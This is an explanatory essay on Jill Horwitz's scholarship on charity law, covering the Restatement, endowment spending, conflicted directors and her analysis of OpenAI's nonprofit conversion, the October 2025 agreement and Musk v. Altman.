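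Lawyers who work with charities praised the Restatement. Terri Cammarano, general counsel of the Cedars-Sinai hospital system in Los Angeles, suggested that advising a charity without it might be malpractice. Judge Carolyn Kuhl told the symposium that without the Restatement, judges might have to rely on scattered case citations lacking the wider context, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *UCLA Law Symposium on The Restatement of The Law, Charities*.

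Much of this praise comes from people who took part in the symposium, and some comes from a profile by Horwitz's own law school. In that profile, Roberta Ramo, a former president of the Institute, said that judges consult the book, but she named no case. The evidence that regulators use it is better. In its 2020 guidance on endowments, the Massachusetts attorney general's office told charities to consider their fiduciary duties, including those set out in the Restatement. The official text had not yet been published, so the office was relying on the approved drafts.

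About 40 people attended the symposium, including regulators from California, Texas, New York and Pennsylvania, according to the American Law Institute's *UCLA Law Review Issue on the Restatement of the Law* (2023). Some of the papers challenged the Restatement or the law it describes. Atinuke Adediran argued that the Restatement has a gap on how a charity's donors relate to its purpose. In her abstract in the UCLA Law Review's *UCLA Symposium on the Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, she contends that charities can align their purposes with their donors' personal or professional identities, and that some would benefit from doing so. Horwitz holds that directors may not consider donors' private ends when they make decisions. The two positions are compatible if the donors' identity only helps to shape a public purpose, as when doctors fund a clinic, but a board would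 need to know when it is serving a private end instead.

In *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, Lloyd Mayer of Notre Dame Law School considered complaints that attorneys general are too political and enforce too little. Mayer found fundamental flaws in the proposals for sweeping reform and supported smaller changes. Courts would have to approve any settlement an attorney general negotiates, and substantial donors, but not their heirs, could enforce the explicit written terms of their gifts. The violinist would probably have standing under the donor rule if $500,000 counts as a substantial gift.

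McLaughlin, the Associate Reporter, raises the most serious difficulty. Many states have adopted both the Uniform Trust Code and the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, model statutes that loosen cy pres and deviation in different ways. In *Laws Governing Restrictions on Charitable Gifts*, McLaughlin (2023) argues that the result is incoherent, confuses courts and favours donors and charities with good lawyers. For instance, the second statute covers charitable corporations but not a charitable trust with a bank as trustee, so the rules for the violinist's gift could depend on who holds it.

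That conflicts with the Restatement's aim of one law for every legal form, and Reporters can do little about it, because a Restatement can't override a statute. McLaughlin, in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, calls for a new uniform act with a single rule on donors' suits. She reports that courts have gradually become more accepting of such suits, and that the states that allow them have not had a surge of vexatious cases. If she is right about the trend, the chapter on standing may become outdated sooner than the rest of the book.

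### Endowments in a crisis

Horwitz used the Restatement's rules in her 2023 symposium essay on restricted assets. Section 2.04 lets a charity spend as much of an endowment as is prudent, given the fund's purposes and how long it should last. Almost a third of states presume that spending more than 7% of a fund's value in a year is imprudent. Only Pennsylvania raised its ceiling during the pandemic, from 7% to 10%.

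The sums looked large to people facing layoffs. University endowments alone totaled roughly $821 billion in the 2021 fiscal year. Boards had set aside some of this money themselves and could legally spend it, and estimates of that share range from 12% to 55%. If the higher estimates are right, many universities that said they couldn't touch their endowments had more choice than they admitted.

Horwitz argues against letting boards lift restrictions, first because people tend to think their own crisis is unique. She mentions a search of North American newspapers that found the word "unprecedented" 8,480 times. Managers also want to save their own organisation. A failing charity that spends its endowment to put off bankruptcy may leave nothing for a healthier one that could have served the same people.

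Against critics such as Madoff, Horwitz argues that dead donors' control weakens over time, because nobody is left to complain and broad words such as "education" and "health" change their meaning. A scholarship for "promising young Christian men", for example, becomes easier to open to others. She also argues that if boards could break restrictions in an emergency, donors might spend the money while they are alive to direct it, or avoid charities altogether. She gives the example of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company whose managers are free to advance Mark Zuckerberg's interests as well as its stated mission.

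The legal scholar Henry Hansmann raised a question of fairness between generations in 1990, when he argued that endowments take from the present to help a richer future. Horwitz replies that growth now looks less certain, and that purposes such as health and education outlast any one charity. The second point shows that future people will need hospitals and universities, but not that they will need the money more than people do now.

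Courts can still change restrictions, so Horwitz considers the law strict but not cruel. Her argument is weaker when a charity needs a quick decision, since one that can't make next month's payroll may not last until the court rules.

She returned to the subject when the federal government cut universities' funding. In *Universities Hit by US Funding Drain Have Legal Means to Recover*, Horwitz urged universities not to break the law to reach their endowments and said they didn't need to. Her co-author Ellen Aprill instead emphasized, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Endowments Aren’t Blank Checks*, that most colleges are freer to draw on their endowments than they may realise. About 80% of Harvard's 14,000 endowment funds are reserved for specific uses, which leaves the university some freedom to use the rest.

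Horwitz's full-length article, "Is the Endowment for Us?", appeared in the Northwestern University Law Review in 2026. The 2023 essay drew on an unpublished manuscript, "The Endowment Is Not For You", and allowed exceptions only for threats on the scale of nuclear war or world-ending climate change. The later article still concludes that existing law almost always gives charities the tools they need. But the abstract in the American Bar Foundation's *Speaker Series* adds that the Trump administration's targeting of some charities, particularly universities, may well justify an exception. This is in tension with her point about bias, because a university under political attack might overrate its own emergency.

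### Directors with two loyalties

The article on the duty of loyalty, published online in July 2025 and in a 2026 issue of Nonprofit Policy Forum, discusses directors who join a board to represent someone else. A student on a university's board, for example, may feel bound to oppose any fee increase. Aprill and Horwitz say a student who votes as the students' representative fails in the role, because the duty is owed to the university in light of its purposes. The University of California gives its student regent a full vote and describes the regent as a trustee for the people of the state. Virginia Tech's student representatives are not board members and have no vote.

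Directors who sit on the boards of two related organisations face a similar problem. California's statute on shared directors covers only people who are on both boards, so a charity could avoid it by putting an employee on a subsidiary's board. The Restatement and two model nonprofit statutes cover more cases. None of the statutes deals with the student, though, and the Restatement's general duty depends on directors noticing their own conflicts. Aprill and Horwitz call existing law "at best, incomplete". They suggest that charities write rules that also cover non-financial conflicts. If an organisation wants its appointee to protect its interests, they suggest that it get the appointee's written agreement to act as its fiduciary too.

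Taking away a representative's vote may not solve the problem either, since someone who only attends meetings can still distort a board's decisions. Aprill and Horwitz support this point by citing a 2024 article about OpenAI that they wrote with Rose Chan Loui. Their discussion doesn't otherwise mention the company.

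## How did she come to comment on OpenAI, and what has she said?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and added a for-profit business in 2019. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and within days the board took him back.

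Most of the news coverage was about Altman, but Horwitz, who had studied hospital conversions since the 1990s and had recently finished the Restatement, thought the charity mattered more. In January 2024 she published "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI" in the journal Tax Notes with Ellen Aprill and Rose Chan Loui, the executive director of UCLA's centre on nonprofits. They also wrote a shorter version for a Columbia Law School blog.

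### A charity with companies underneath it

The 2024 blog post *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* describes four entities. The nonprofit, a tax-exempt Delaware charity, was at the top. It owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which tax law treats as part of the nonprofit.

OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of the third, a for-profit limited partnership called OpenAI LP. The general partner in such a partnership runs the business, while the limited partners mostly supply money. Employees and outside investors put money into OpenAI LP, accepting a cap on their returns and agreeing that the partnership would follow the charity's purposes.

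The partnership owned most of the fourth entity, OpenAI LLC, and Microsoft held a minority share. OpenAI GP LLC managed this company too, so the charity's board controlled both businesses even though investors had first claim on much of the profit. In its operating agreement, the company advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the charity's purposes therefore govern the whole enterprise. The directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of those purposes, and no corporate structure will protect the charity if the directors neglect those duties. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman had no financial interest in the for-profit businesses. They seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him, and the three scholars write that, if so, the directors were acting responsibly.

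Evidence from 2026 gives that "if" some support. Harrison Dupré reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Murati did not believe he was telling the truth. But this concerns what Altman told an executive and doesn't show what the directors knew when they dismissed him.

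In the blog post, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz also wrote that a new board that dissolved the charity or changed its purposes would have to follow state procedures, which usually include notice to regulators, and keep the existing assets charitable. Delaware courts treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes, much as the Restatement does. They doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could effectively oppose people who stood to gain from a business then worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

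### What the charity would be owed

By October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and Altman had confirmed that it was considering a new structure. Horwitz told the Associated Press that when the nonprofit and for-profit sides of a joint venture are in conflict, the charitable purpose must always win. She said the board was responsible for ensuring this first, and then regulators and courts.

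Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, replied that any restructuring would leave the nonprofit thriving and give it full value for its stake. *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) also quoted Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable, who said regulators often defer to a board's business judgment if its members don't stand to gain from the deal. Under Horwitz's rule, one interest must win when there is a conflict, but the directors usually decide first whether a conflict exists.

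A month later, in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control*, Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024) tried to work out what "full value" would include. The nonprofit would be owed the value of its share in the business and should also be paid for giving up control. Investment bankers typically value control at 20% to 40% of a company, which for OpenAI would have been about $31 billion to $63 billion.

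The right to future profits was harder to price. Investors could collect up to 100 times their money before the nonprofit received any of the gains. If they had put in $10 billion, OpenAI would have to make $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. Horwitz and her co-authors called this a high bar because only ten companies in the past decade had returned more than 100 times the amount invested in them.

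They compared the case with the conversions of health insurers and hospitals in the 1990s. Blue Cross in California paid $3.2 billion to set up two health foundations. Critics later pointed out that investors in such conversions soon made even greater gains, and a regulator who accepts a low valuation can't easily recover the difference afterward.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

OpenAI (2024) published its plan that December. The for-profit would run the business and become a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. It had raised only $137 million in cash donations in its early years.

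In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), Chan Loui and Horwitz applied the cy pres test, which asks whether a charity's purpose has become unlawful, impossible, wasteful or impracticable before allowing it to change. They considered OpenAI's purpose plainly lawful and possible. They also argued that it wasn't wasteful, since OpenAI was complaining of too little money, not too much. This left "impracticable", a ground that courts rarely apply. They doubted that investors' dislike of the rules would be enough, because the nonprofit exists "to protect humanity, not to win the race".

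That reading depends on which version of the purpose a court uses. The 2024 articles quoted OpenAI's original purpose, which was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Under that wording, OpenAI could argue that building advanced systems is the purpose and that it can't build them without investors. The later version, which Chan Loui and Horwitz quoted in 2025, is to make sure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and it lets the nonprofit carry out or fund AI research. (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) The later wording makes Chan Loui and Horwitz's case much stronger, because a charity can fund research without owning a leading AI company.

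It also means that the nonprofit might serve its purpose without running the company, which Chan Loui and Horwitz accepted on three conditions. The nonprofit would have to receive fair market value, including payment for the control it gave up, and enough liquid resources to operate. More than half its directors would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work should include monitoring and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

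Horwitz's argument is about charity law. In these articles and interviews she doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is, and much of her reasoning would apply equally to a music school that wanted to become a shelter.

### The reversal and the October 2025 agreement

In April 2025 legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees also opposed the plan in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, *Not for Private Gain* (2025). On 5 May, following talks with both attorneys general and with civic leaders, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a letter to California's attorney general ten days later, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with its legal obligations and rejected a petition's claim that it had breached a charitable trust.

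In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), Horwitz questioned what the nonprofit's "control" of OpenAI would mean. She asked how the nonprofit's purpose would govern the company if the nonprofit only appointed directors and decided whether to sell shares to the public. Drawing on the experience of nonprofit hospitals that merged with for-profit ones, she said such combinations need oversight, and that the organisation should pay for it "because the entity has all the money". She expected the attorneys general to stay involved.

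They did, and on 28 October 2025 both announced that they would not object to a revised plan. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table compares the terms with Horwitz's requests. The first three requests come from her article with Chan Loui, which assumed that the nonprofit would lose control, and the last comes from her Axios interview.

| Request | October 2025 terms |
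|---|---|
| Fair value, including liquid resources | 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, a warrant for more, and free services from the company |
| A majority of directors with no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners | At least two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, within a year |
| Monitoring of AI companies, with reports on them | A nonprofit safety committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, and yearly public reports by the company on its own progress |
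| Oversight paid for by OpenAI | The nonprofit pays for California's reviews of certain major changes |

The terms partly answer her question about control. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of its material assets and almost any new share that carries a vote for directors. When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. In all other decisions they may also weigh shareholders' interests, whereas under the 2024 structure the charity's purposes came first in every decision.

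The oversight terms are narrower than Horwitz wanted. The agreement lets California charge for experts when it reviews events such as a change of control or mission, but provides no such payment for routine supervision. The nonprofit also pays the bill, although the company has most of the revenue.

Still, the regulators did better than the blog post had led readers to expect. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year, for which Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired outside lawyers and the financial firm Moelis. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets were used for their intended purpose.

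It is harder to say whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Under the old terms, it would have received whatever remained after investors reached their caps, which on the simplified figures in the November 2024 article meant everything above the first $1 trillion of returns. Its 26% stake gives it a share from the first dollar. The nonprofit is therefore better off under the new terms if total returns stay below about $1.35 trillion, and worse off if they go higher. This comparison ignores the warrant, which gives the nonprofit more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and any new shares that reduce its percentage.

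### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI and later founded a competing company, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming they had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. Both said they had never made such a promise. The three-week trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In its last week, lawyers questioned Altman about alleged lying and his dealings with companies that do business with OpenAI, according to AInauten's *Musk v. Altman week 3*, a summary of a 15 May MIT Technology Review report.

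Horwitz told MIT Technology Review that the nonprofit lacked a voice, money and staff, and that the public interest would lose no matter who won the case.

Early in 2025, the Delaware attorney general's office had similarly warned that the two sides were paying too little attention to the public's interest. Musk had a rival business, and OpenAI had investors to protect. But "whoever won" may go too far, because a ruling for Musk could have established that OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. The public might have gained from that, depending on what the judge then ordered.

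The court never got that far, because on 18 May the nine jurors found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

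The verdict therefore doesn't determine whether OpenAI adhered to its charitable purpose or what the attorneys general may do. Bonta's office had reserved all its rights in the October agreement, which also depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told the office.

### Does the nonprofit lack money, staff and a voice?

OpenAI describes the Foundation very differently. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) called it "one of the best resourced philanthropic organizations ever" because of its $130 billion stake. He announced that it would first commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning practical ways to reduce AI's risks, but gave no deadline for spending the money.

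The stake consists of shares, and to fund salaries or grants from shares, a charity has to sell them, borrow against them or receive dividends. OpenAI was still private at the time of the trial, so its shares had no public market. Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans* reported that the next month OpenAI announced a confidential filing for a stock market listing.

The Foundation did have cash to give away by then. In March it had pledged $1 billion in grants, which it aimed to spend within the year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). That is less than 1% of the stake's value, but a large budget for any charity. Horwitz was right if she meant that the nonprofit had little money to spend compared with its wealth on paper, but wrong by May 2026 if she meant that it had none.

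Her earlier objection also applies to some of the planned spending. She and Chan Loui had written that work in health care, however good, has little to do with ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The Foundation's mission has not changed, so its directors should be able to explain how a grant for medical data serves that mission. They can more easily justify spending on AI resilience.

Her point about staff was stronger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Foundation named several key leaders only in March, among them the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The OpenAI Foundation's news page shows that it was still advertising for people to help build it later that year. The California agreement lets the nonprofit use the company's employees, research and AI models without charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final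 decision on what it reasonably needs. These employees could help the Foundation run a grant programme, but they would be poorly placed to check their own employer.

The Foundation has plenty of formal power, but when the new structure took effect, seven of its eight directors also served on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Altman looks like a counterexample, though the board reversed it within days.

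OpenAI describes every director except Altman as independent, and serving on both boards does not in itself give a director a financial stake in the company. But a shared director still has two sets of duties, a problem Aprill and Horwitz discussed in their article on loyalty. California's remedy is yearly training on those duties, which the company's own compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

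The Foundation's board had grown to eleven by October 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined only the Foundation's board, giving it its second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but the review accepts Christiano's appointment as enough.

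Nine of the eleven directors thus still had duties to both organisations. They may soon have more cash to direct, because the Foundation could sell some of its ordinary shares once there is a public market for them, and use the money to hire its own experts. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's power to choose the company's board comes from a special type of share called Class N, and that it would keep that power even if it sold its whole 26% stake.
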